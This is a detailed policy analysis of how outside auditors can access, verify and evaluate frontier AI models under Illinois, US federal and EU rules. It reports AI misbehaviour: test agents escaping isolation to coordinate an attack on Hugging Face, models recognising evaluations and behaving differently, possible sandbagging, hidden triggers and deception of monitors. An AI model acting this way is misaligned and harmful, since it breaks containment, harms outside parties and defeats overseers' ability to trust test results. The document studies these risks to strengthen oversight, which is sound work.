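The Commission can require the developer to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. If Tarn could read the evaluators' virology questions as they arrived, it could write a filter for those questions before the next round of tests. None of the American access clauses covers logging.

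| Instrument | What the examiner can demand | Who sets the security rules | Must the report list restrictions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Materials reasonably necessary | Developer | Not expressly |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Materials, records, personnel, systems and other necessary information | Developer | Not expressly |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | The same, for continuing monitoring as well | Developer, within narrow limits | Yes |
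| New York bill | Materials reasonably necessary, at a level the state office sets | State office, by regulation | Depends on the regulations |
| EU regulation | The model, weights, source code and infrastructure, up to employee-level access | Commission | No rule, but the Commission decides its own access |

### Whether "materials" includes the model

Suppose Tarn's Illinois auditor wants to test the model on the virology questions, because Tarn's framework requires extra safeguards if the model scores above 60 per cent. Tarn offers its own test records but refuses access to the model. The Act doesn't define "materials", so both sides have to argue from the rest of the text about whether the term includes the model.

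Tarn would argue that the surrounding words describe documents. The clause's only example is the unredacted versions of published materials, and copying, keeping and removing are things people do with papers and files. The Act's definition of "deploy" refers to making a model available to a third party for research or evaluation, so the legislature knew how to describe outside testing of a model and didn't do so in the access clause. Tarn might add that the federal bill puts "systems" next to "materials", as if "materials" alone were not enough, though that is weak evidence of what Illinois legislators meant.

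The auditor would argue from the purpose of the clause. It covers "all" materials the auditor needs, and its example is expressly not a complete list. One of the auditor's jobs is to check the ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If Tarn announces that its model can't help a novice make a pathogen, Tarn's records show only what Tarn found, and querying the model may be the only independent check. Model weights are also files, which somebody can copy or remove as easily as a report. The Act also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and financial auditors routinely observe or repeat a procedure instead of just reading about it.

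The auditor has the better argument for a right to query or inspect the model when records can't settle the claim. On that reading, the right covers only the access needed to check the claim. An auditor might have a right to the weights when checking a claim that the model contains no hidden trigger, but not when checking who signed a form.

An Illinois auditor may have a stronger right to query the model than to interview the people who tested it, because the word "material" doesn't naturally cover an engineer. Tarn's second auditor interviewed staff and watched an engineer try to copy the weights. A developer in Illinois could plausibly refuse both, and the auditor's best response would be to withhold a clean finding. Adding "personnel" and "systems" to the Act would largely solve this problem.

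### Access by agreement

Some developers have voluntarily given outsiders more access than the Illinois Act clearly requires, well before the first audits fall due. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version of an Anthropic risk report with five passages that the public version leaves out. Anthropic had also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions about the report.

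In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reported that six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, and that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

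Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it defined beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may tell the public whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work under "scoped rules of access" for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. The assessors publish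 independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research also obtained the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but OpenAI's pilot appears to be much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that the pilot breaks Altman's September pledge but plausibly meets OpenAI's commitment under the White House Accord, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

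The criticism of the pledge is fair, but teams with a narrow remit can still answer a narrow question thoroughly. These teams also have six weeks, or about 30 business days, which is far more time than earlier evaluators had. Charnock and colleagues recommend at least 20 business days, and testers had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Apart from the conflicts of interest that come with working inside a company, the larger weakness of this arrangement is that it is voluntary. The developer helps choose who comes in and what they study, and it can decline to renew the arrangement after an embarrassing report. An auditor with a statutory right to access depends less on the developer's goodwill.

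### A finding without its evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows both the benefits and the limits of deep access for the public. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information", which is much broader than the categories in the October announcement. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important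 evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

A reader therefore knows METR's conclusion and roughly how much of it rests on redacted evidence, but can't check the reasoning. This matters more than usual because much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second expert might have read it differently.

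A comparison in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows that the access was still valuable. In its public August report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the unpublished version, it gave a central estimate only slightly under two. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

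The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but only readers of the private version could see how close the two numbers were. If a developer published such a report to comply with the Illinois Act, its auditor would have a right to the unredacted text and would have to consider whether the public wording was misleading.

Redaction does less harm when a public official can read the full text. In Illinois, the Attorney General would normally receive the same redacted audit report as everybody else. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could read an IVO's full report and its supporting materials. If an official thought a redaction in the public version was too broad, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it.

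### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, a benchmark called ExploitGym, measured how well the agents could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to share a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

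Goyal and colleagues cite the outside investigation as an example of how little authority auditors have. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining seven agreed questions. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the researchers' own account, confirms all of this, but its details make some of the limits look less serious and others more serious.

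The ban on querying the model looks less serious. OpenAI told the investigators that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators did get the raw reasoning of the agents involved, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The original plan gave the investigators only two days on site and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries.

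They also tested whether the larger collection was complete by picking 100 messages at random and trying to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. If the work had stopped after two days, as planned, the report would have depended on a much smaller selection made by the company under investigation.

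Even six days was far too short to read everything, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have caught one.

OpenAI's control over publication had a visible but limited effect. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it. They also admitted that fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

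The scope is the most serious limit. The seven questions were:

1. Which models took part, and were they in use or only under test?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the benchmark contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the investigation described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, lists what the agreement left out, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended and whether the planned fixes were any good. Greenblatt adds that the agents kept compromising OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, the last day the investigation covered.

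OpenAI therefore shared plenty of evidence about the agents, but the investigators had no mandate to judge the company. A regulator would want to know about both the agents and the company. An auditor under the Illinois Act couldn't let a list like this limit the audit, because the Act determines what the audit covers. Every framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the auditor has to check whether the developer did what it described.

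### The developer's case for limits

Besides embarrassing developers, outside access can put their models and their customers' privacy at risk. Goyal and colleagues note that people can use even an ordinary API to work out characteristics of a model, extract some of its training data or train an imitation on its answers (distillation). Somebody who stole the weights would have the whole product and could remove its safeguards. Records of how customers use a model contain private conversations that those customers never agreed to let an auditor read. Anthropic adds that it does not publish everything because some safety information would help malicious users and details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive.

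These are strong reasons not to publish information, because a competitor can't unlearn it, but much weaker reasons to withhold it from an auditor who reads it in the developer's office under a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is good evidence of this, since a company with a great deal to protect decided it could give six outsiders roughly the same tools as its own risk team. Some risk remains, because any additional reader might leak something, and a smaller developer might find it harder than Anthropic to supervise visitors.

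Protecting the weights is a good reason to control how an auditor works, but it rarely justifies refusing the tests, since they can run on the developer's own machines. To protect private conversations, Tarn could remove names and account details and let the auditor choose a random sample to read in a secure room with no outside connection. The public copy of the audit report can omit trade secrets as long as the regulator can read the original.

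### On-site review and a record of refusals

If auditors reviewing material on site can't copy anything or take notes, they will struggle to support their findings six months later, and nobody else will be able to repeat their work. Illinois legislators evidently expected auditors to keep notes, because they exempted auditors' notes and work papers from freedom-of-information requests when officials hold them.

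An auditor can still do a good audit if notes must stay in the building, provided that Tarn stores them under seal and lets the auditor and the regulator return to them. The Illinois clause appears to allow a complete ban on note-taking, which would prevent a good audit.

An auditor should also report each restriction. The FRONTIER Act would require this of IVOs, and Apollo Research and METR negotiated similar rights for themselves. Illinois auditors could do it in the part of the report that covers their methodology. A general remark that "access was limited in some respects" would be nearly useless, because a reader couldn't tell which findings it affected. A useful entry would record what the auditor asked for, what the developer refused and why, what it offered instead, and what the auditor could no longer conclude. For Tarn, it might read:

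> On 3 March we asked to put the virology questions to the released model. On 10 March Tarn refused, citing public safety, and gave us its own test records instead. They show a score of 52 per cent, below the level at which Tarn's framework requires extra safeguards. We could not confirm that the released model would get this score, so we make no finding on whether Tarn needed those safeguards.

This entry reveals no secret, so Tarn would find it hard to justify redacting it, and the Attorney General would know exactly what to ask Tarn about.

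## Showing that the audited model is the model in use

An auditor who can ask a model anything still has to know which model they are querying. Tarn's second auditor had good access but treated one version's records as evidence about another because both had the same product name.

### What has to match

For audit purposes, two systems are the same model if they match in every respect that could change the audit's finding, so how much has to match depends on the finding.

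Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users and has looser safeguards. An auditor can test Mythos to measure the virology knowledge in both forms, but has to test Fable to find out whether the public can access that knowledge.

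For a finding about safeguards, then, the filters, the tools the model can use and the system prompt (the instructions the developer adds to every conversation) have to match as well as the weights. The precision of the weights can also matter, because developers often round them to save memory. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a general knowledge test on Meta's Llama 3.1. A heavily rounded version scored 51.4 per cent and a more precise one 58.9 per cent, though the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in.

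A sound audit can fail to describe the model in use if the auditor examined a different version, the developer changed the system afterwards, or the model detected the test and behaved differently.

The first can happen without concealment. METR (2026) published its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but they date from 23 September and concern a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". METR discloses this, so readers at least know to ask what Anthropic changed in the seven weeks between.

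Changes made after an audit are harder to track because many of them don't alter the model's weights. A developer can loosen a filter in an afternoon, for example, and every test of the weights will give the same result as before.

### When a model recognises a test

A model can also pass every check of its identity and still behave differently in an audit than in use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports findings from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on models it tested before release. In 96 per cent of runs of one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

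A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on the thought, and Anthropic's own figure comes closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an AI judge scored transcripts of Anthropic's behavioural audits using readings of the model's internal activity. In 43 per cent of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, the judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

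Other evidence is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and tentative experiment that gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent of runs but barely affected Fable 5.1's, which went from 57 to 53 per cent.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found the opposite pattern at OpenAI. All six models studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and correct and incorrect descriptions of that purpose moved the results in opposite directions. Some of the failures may therefore have come from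 models guessing wrongly what the tester wanted.

An auditor can't correct for this by marking every good result down a little, because the error could go either way. The most worrying case is a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test. Suppose such a model misbehaves in 20 per cent of the situations where it suspects nothing, and an auditor runs 100 scenarios. If it suspects nothing in any of them, the chance of a spotless record is

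$$0.8^{100} \approx 2 \times 10^{-10}$$

so a spotless record would practically rule this model out. If it suspects a test in 96 scenarios, only four are informative, and the chance rises to

$$0.8^{4} \approx 0.41$$

A genuinely well-behaved model always produces a clean record, so a clean record is now only about two and a half times as likely from the good model as from the bad one. AISI's figure means that Mythos 5.2's good behaviour in a test it probably noticed is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though the figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 is the bad kind of model.

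Other evidence is less affected when a model suspects it is being tested. Serious misconduct in a test still needs an explanation. A high score on a virology test is still evidence of capability, since recognising a test doesn't supply the answers, though a low score could be sandbagging. The record of who signed the release form doesn't depend on what the model suspects.

Auditors can also measure the problem by running the same task with and without obvious signs of a test, as peralice did, or by comparing test results with a sample of decisions from real use. Neither method settles every dispute. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected the tests.

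The technical methods below deal with versions and changes. They can't help with test recognition, because a model that behaves differently in a test has the same weights during the test as it does in use.

### Fingerprints

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint, and the fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights.

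The auditor computes the fingerprint of the weights when testing the model and writes it in the report. Someone later computes the fingerprint of the weights on Tarn's servers. If the two fingerprints match, the files are identical.

Fingerprinting a model takes very little computation and works on a model of any size. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills two terabytes, and a computer that processes one gigabyte a second would fingerprint it in about 33 minutes.

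The fingerprint can cover more than the weights. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025) compute a fingerprint over a bundle of files that includes the weights and the configuration data. For Tarn, the bundle should also contain the system prompt and the filters. Any change to the bundle then produces a new fingerprint.

But a fingerprint doesn't show how much has changed. Correcting a typo in the system prompt alters it as much as replacing the whole model. It also doesn't show which file the public is using. Tarn could show an inspector the right file and run another, perhaps a cheaper one, much like the dishonest developer in the substituted-answer experiment.

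### Attested secure hardware

Some processors can isolate part of a computer in a trusted execution environment. The chip encrypts the memory inside, so even the computer's owner can't read or alter the work. It can also sign a record of the software it has loaded, using a secret key that never leaves the chip. Outsiders can check this signature from another machine, a process called remote attestation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes attestation as evidence tying a computation's output to its program code.

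Schnabl and colleagues built an audit on this:

1. The secure environment starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The developer and the auditor check the chip's signature before trusting it.
2. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test. Neither can see what the other sent.
3. The environment fingerprints the weights, the test program and the test questions, then runs the test.
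4. The chip signs a record linking the three fingerprints to the result, which goes into a public log.
5. When members of the public use the model, another secure environment loads it, and stops if the fingerprint differs from the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed record linking it to the audited model.

Steps 1 to 4 prove that a particular test gave a particular result on particular weights. The fifth step closes the gap that fingerprints leave. It would have caught Tarn's mistake because, as Schnabl and colleagues note, it prevents a developer from accidentally releasing the wrong version. Microsoft already runs a similar service. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), anyone can verify which versions of the model, system prompt and underlying software Microsoft has approved for it.

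The signature doesn't show that the test was any good. Everyone also has to trust the company that makes the hardware, because a flaw in the chip could expose the weights or let someone forge a result.

The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a rounded version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors. This cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a graphics processor. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches its price for ordinary processors without the secure environment.

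Later hardware has removed most of this slowdown. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described secure graphics processors as unable to work together on one job. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, then measured eight of them working together on models with up to 397 billion parameters. The security features slowed the running of models by about 1 to 3 per cent when configured well, but could slow it by 30 to 40 per cent when configured badly. Training slowed by 10 to 13 per cent.

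Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business. They assumed the hardware was secure and didn't measure how long attestation takes. They measured speed but did not run an audit, so the 8-billion-parameter prototype is still the larger demonstration of the whole procedure. But expense is no longer a good reason to refuse a bigger demonstration.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Tarn could use one to prove that its audited model gave a certain answer, while keeping the weights secret and without requiring anyone to trust a chip.

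Tarn first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without disclosing them, as a fingerprint does. Software then rewrites the model's computation as a long series of additions and multiplications, called a circuit. Tarn runs the model and constructs a proof that

$$C(x, w) = y$$

where $C$ is the circuit, $x$ is the question, $w$ is the secret weights and $y$ is the answer. The auditor checks the proof using the commitment, the question and the answer. If the question is confidential as well, Tarn can move it to the secret side and prove only that it came from an approved list.

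The auditor's check can be much quicker than the computation because two different polynomials of degree $d$ or less agree at no more than $d$ points. If Tarn's claim is equivalent to two polynomials being equal, the auditor can compare them at one point chosen at random from $p$ possibilities. A false claim passes with a probability of at most $d/p$, which is one in a thousand trillion when $d = 1{,}000$ and $p = 10^{18}$. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) describes proof systems that use a check of this kind on each layer of the circuit, starting at the answer and working back to the question.

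Constructing the proof is the slow part. The largest model that Scaramuzza and colleagues measured was an image classifier with 3.5 million parameters, and each proof took about 7.8 seconds. Sanjaya and colleagues needed 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens from GPT-2, an early language model, on a machine that generated them in less than a tenth of a second. Their own method is up to 6.84 times faster, but proving would still take more than 200 times as long as generating.

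Specialised systems have produced proofs for larger models. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes one that proved a 13-billion-parameter model's processing of 2,048 tokens in under 15 minutes. Another took 150 seconds per token on an 8-billion-parameter model, so proving a 300-token answer would take twelve and a half hours. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs, and rated the technique as still requiring research and development.

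Some compromises require less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a full proof for a 7-billion-parameter model took 388.3 seconds, while its own protocol took milliseconds. In that protocol, the auditor checks only the activations along a path through the network, and the proof discloses the weights on that path. The proof is also larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for the full proof.

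Even a full proof covers only the computation that Tarn chose to prove, so a dishonest developer could prove things about the audited model while serving the public a different one. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the "deployment integrity gap" and suggest closing it with attested hardware or a tamper-evident record of every answer the service gives. The proof also concerns a rounded version of the model, so an auditor has to check that the rounding is too small to affect the finding.

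### A model that changes every week

Suppose Tarn releases a new version of its model every Monday, and its auditor tests it once, in the first week of March. The tested version is in use for one week of the year.

Fingerprints alone would show only that the other 51 versions are different. They become much more useful if Tarn has to record each version's fingerprint in both a dated log and its safety test records. The auditor can then match the two lists in an hour. A release without a matching test record breaches Tarn's promise to test before release, and this check would have exposed Tarn's untested version immediately.

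With attested hardware, Tarn could rerun the auditor's automated tests every Monday without seeing the questions, and the signed results would go straight into the log. This wouldn't work for tests that take human experts a month. The results would also become less informative if Tarn used each week's scores to train the next version to do better on the tests.

The auditor might also want to know what Tarn did to the model between Mondays. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes that developers record cryptographic evidence during fine-tuning, so that secure hardware can later recompute selected parts of the training. An auditor could use this to check that Tarn made the new version from the old one using the training it described, but not that the training was harmless.

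Zero-knowledge proofs work poorly for models that are updated often. After each update, the model no longer matches the commitment, and earlier proofs don't apply to the new version. If one question takes 15 minutes to prove, a 1,000-question test takes 250 hours (more than ten days) on one machine, and Tarn would have replaced the model by then.

Because an annual test cannot cover all 52 versions, the annual audit should support a claim about how Tarn releases them. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodically reviewing slow-changing things, such as governance, in depth, monitoring fast-changing things automatically, and adding reviews after major changes. Tarn's auditor could therefore find that every version released that year had passed the required tests, and attach the list of fingerprints. A finding about one version's behaviour would lapse when Tarn replaced that version.

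### When a change is substantial

Requiring extra reviews after major changes takes a rule for which changes are major, and existing laws and proposals handle this differently. California and Illinois both let large developers decide which modifications are substantial enough to require a new transparency report. Neither state requires a new audit after a substantial modification.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have to file a new report only if the change had undone its earlier favourable finding. The EU Code instead presumes that a new model needs outside evaluation unless an exception applies. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

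The federal test is the best suited to audits, because a tiny change can undo a safeguard and a large one can leave it intact, but the IVO has to learn of the change first. The EU definition is more precise, though it gives a provider that updates its system every week a reason to plan for as many changes as possible in advance.

If developers define what counts as a substantial update, they could make large changes through frequent small updates. Suppose Tarn adopted the same 1 per cent computing threshold it might use for expert opinions, and each weekly update used 0.5 per cent. No update would count as substantial, yet after a year Tarn would have added 26 per cent. If Tarn instead had to add up all the training since the last audited version, the third update would exceed the threshold. Changes to the system prompt and the filters would need a separate rule, because they use no training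 computation.

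## How much evidence a finding of compliance needs

Tarn's records for one year might include 20,000 suspected incidents, 400 safety tests and 12 decisions to release a model. Its auditor can't examine all of these records closely, so has to decide how much evidence is enough.

The amount of evidence needed depends partly on assurance, the degree of confidence that an auditor's conclusion should support, and on materiality, the point at which a failure becomes serious enough to matter to the people who rely on the report. The Illinois law also uses the term "substantial compliance" without defining it. The term most naturally means that the developer met the requirements except for immaterial deviations.

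### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants who examine something other than past financial statements, such as a hospital's performance or a company's compliance with a law, can follow *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The standard offers two levels of assurance.

For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of missing a material problem to an acceptably low level, then gives a direct opinion, such as "Tarn complied with its framework". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only whether anything came to their attention that suggested a material problem. The IAASB doesn't attach a percentage to either level.

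Tarn promises that no one person can copy the model. To give limited assurance on that promise, an auditor might read the policy and ask the head of security how it operates. For reasonable assurance, asking is not enough, so the auditor might watch an engineer try to make a copy, as Tarn's second auditor did.

The threshold for materiality is the same for limited and reasonable assurance, because the report's readers need to know about the same problems. An auditor giving limited assurance can't dismiss a failure that would be material under reasonable assurance, but is more likely to miss it. Small failures can also be material when added together.

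The European Union requires reasonable assurance in its yearly audits of very large online platforms and search engines. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) defines this as a "high but not absolute" level of assurance. For each obligation, the auditor has to set a materiality threshold before starting work and state it in the report, which makes it harder to excuse a failure after finding it. An auditor who can't reach reasonable assurance has to explain why.

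The European Commission also requires auditors to analyse three sources of risk. Inherent risk comes from the service and the obligation themselves, control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss a problem, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. Financial auditors often combine them in a simple formula:

$$\text{audit risk} = \text{inherent risk} \times \text{control risk} \times \text{detection risk}$$

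Suppose Tarn's auditor puts the inherent risk of a serious breach at 50 per cent and the control risk at 20 per cent. To keep the audit risk at 1 per cent, the auditor can accept a detection risk of 10 per cent. If weaker controls raised the control risk to 50 per cent, the detection risk would have to fall to 4 per cent, which would take more evidence. The inputs are estimates, so the formula is mainly useful for showing where an auditor should work harder.

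The Illinois Act specifies neither a level of assurance nor a materiality threshold. Two auditors could therefore do very different amounts of work before reaching the same finding.

### Four levels for frontier AI

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier developers. At each higher level, the auditor takes less on trust.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor does | What the auditor could still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Rough cost |
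|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Tests a system through an API, with filters on and off; reads selected documents and interviews key staff | Gaps between documents and practice | Achievable | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Repeats some of the company's tests, reads logs and decision records, interviews staff across departments, and checks that the audited model is the one in use | Problems outside the sample, or sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
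| AAL-3, high | Several years | Has white-box access, can examine any decision, and continuously monitors training and releases | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027, with investment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Adds hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027, with investment | Several million dollars a year |

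Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At the time, they considered only AAL-1 achievable. METR's later arrangement with Anthropic seems to provide much of the access that AAL-2 requires, which suggests that AAL-2 was a realistic near-term goal.

AAL-1 would be a poor fit for the Illinois law because the auditor largely takes the company's statements at face value, whereas an Illinois auditor has to find out whether the developer did what it promised in its framework. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other industries wouldn't call AAL-1 work an audit. In their example of an AAL-2 conclusion, the auditor has repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure, which is much closer to what Illinois needs.

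AAL-2 still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor. An AAL-2 audit might also cost $1 million, the most that Illinois can fine a developer for a first failure to have an audit. That fine alone gives developers little reason to buy a thorough audit, though they have other reasons to comply, including their reputations and the higher maximum fine for later violations.

### What "generally accepted auditing standards" can mean

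The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants normally use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean their rules for auditing financial statements. Those rules are little help in deciding whether a company tested a model for biological risk, so the Act's phrase must cover something broader to be useful.

The best candidates for an evidence standard are ISAE 3000 and the American attestation standards published by the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. Both cover reports on subjects other than financial statements. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, by the AI audit firm BABL AI, argues that these standards already supply the method and that the hard part is deciding what to assess AI systems against. The firm has a commercial interest in the question, but its argument is largely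 right. ISAE 3000 requires an auditor to gather sufficient evidence, keep records that an experienced outsider could follow, and withhold a conclusion or withdraw if the evidence is too weak. It doesn't establish whether fifty virology questions are an adequate test. In Illinois, the developer's own framework supplies some of the missing criteria.

Under the American standards, an "examination" gives reasonable assurance and a "review" gives limited assurance. The Illinois Act requires an "audit", a word that accountants associate with reasonable assurance, and the lead auditor has to certify the results. The Act is therefore better read as requiring reasonable assurance, though an auditor who gave only limited assurance could point out that it mentions neither level.

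The American standards are changing. The AICPA (2026) announced in February that its Auditing Standards Board would seek comments on a revision covering sustainability and other emerging areas. The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* attributes the revision partly to growing demand for assurance on subjects such as cybersecurity and digital assets. According to RSM's *AICPA exposes drafts on sustainability and other attestation standards*, the new rules would apply to work that begins on or after 15 June 2029, although auditors could adopt them early. The first Illinois audits, in 2028, will probably follow the existing rules.

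Standards written specifically for AI cover only parts of the job:

- *Testing.* The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) came out in July. It gives outside evaluators guidance on automated tests of language models, and comes from a network of nine countries and the European Union.
- *Designing evaluations.* ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft from the US standards agency NIST that helps organisations build their own evaluations. The comment period ended on 6 October.
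- *Managing frontier risk.* In June, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people to help write a new standard on this subject, so it is at an early stage.
- *Management systems.* ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for bodies that audit how organisations manage AI under another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* quotes the accountancy body's head of tech policy warning that people sometimes wrongly assume it covers every AI audit.
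- *Certification.* The AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company are piloting a certification for AI systems and agents, which the Journal of Accountancy expects to launch fully in early 2027.

An Illinois auditor in 2028 could reasonably use an attestation standard for the audit as a whole and the best current guidance for each technical test. The auditor should name both in the report, along with the level of assurance. Otherwise the Attorney General would have no definite standard for checking the auditor's work.

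### What a clean sample supports

Tarn promises in its framework that a safety engineer will review every suspected incident within 24 hours. To check this, the auditor takes a random sample from the log of 20,000 entries and finds that Tarn reviewed every entry in the sample on time.

The calculation used earlier for failed safeguards works here too. After a clean random sample of $n$ entries, the 95 per cent upper limit on the share of late reviews is

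$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. A clean sample of 59 entries supports the claim that the failure rate is under 5 per cent, and a clean sample of 299 supports the claim that it is under 1 per cent. Even with the larger clean sample, Tarn's log could still contain nearly 200 late reviews.

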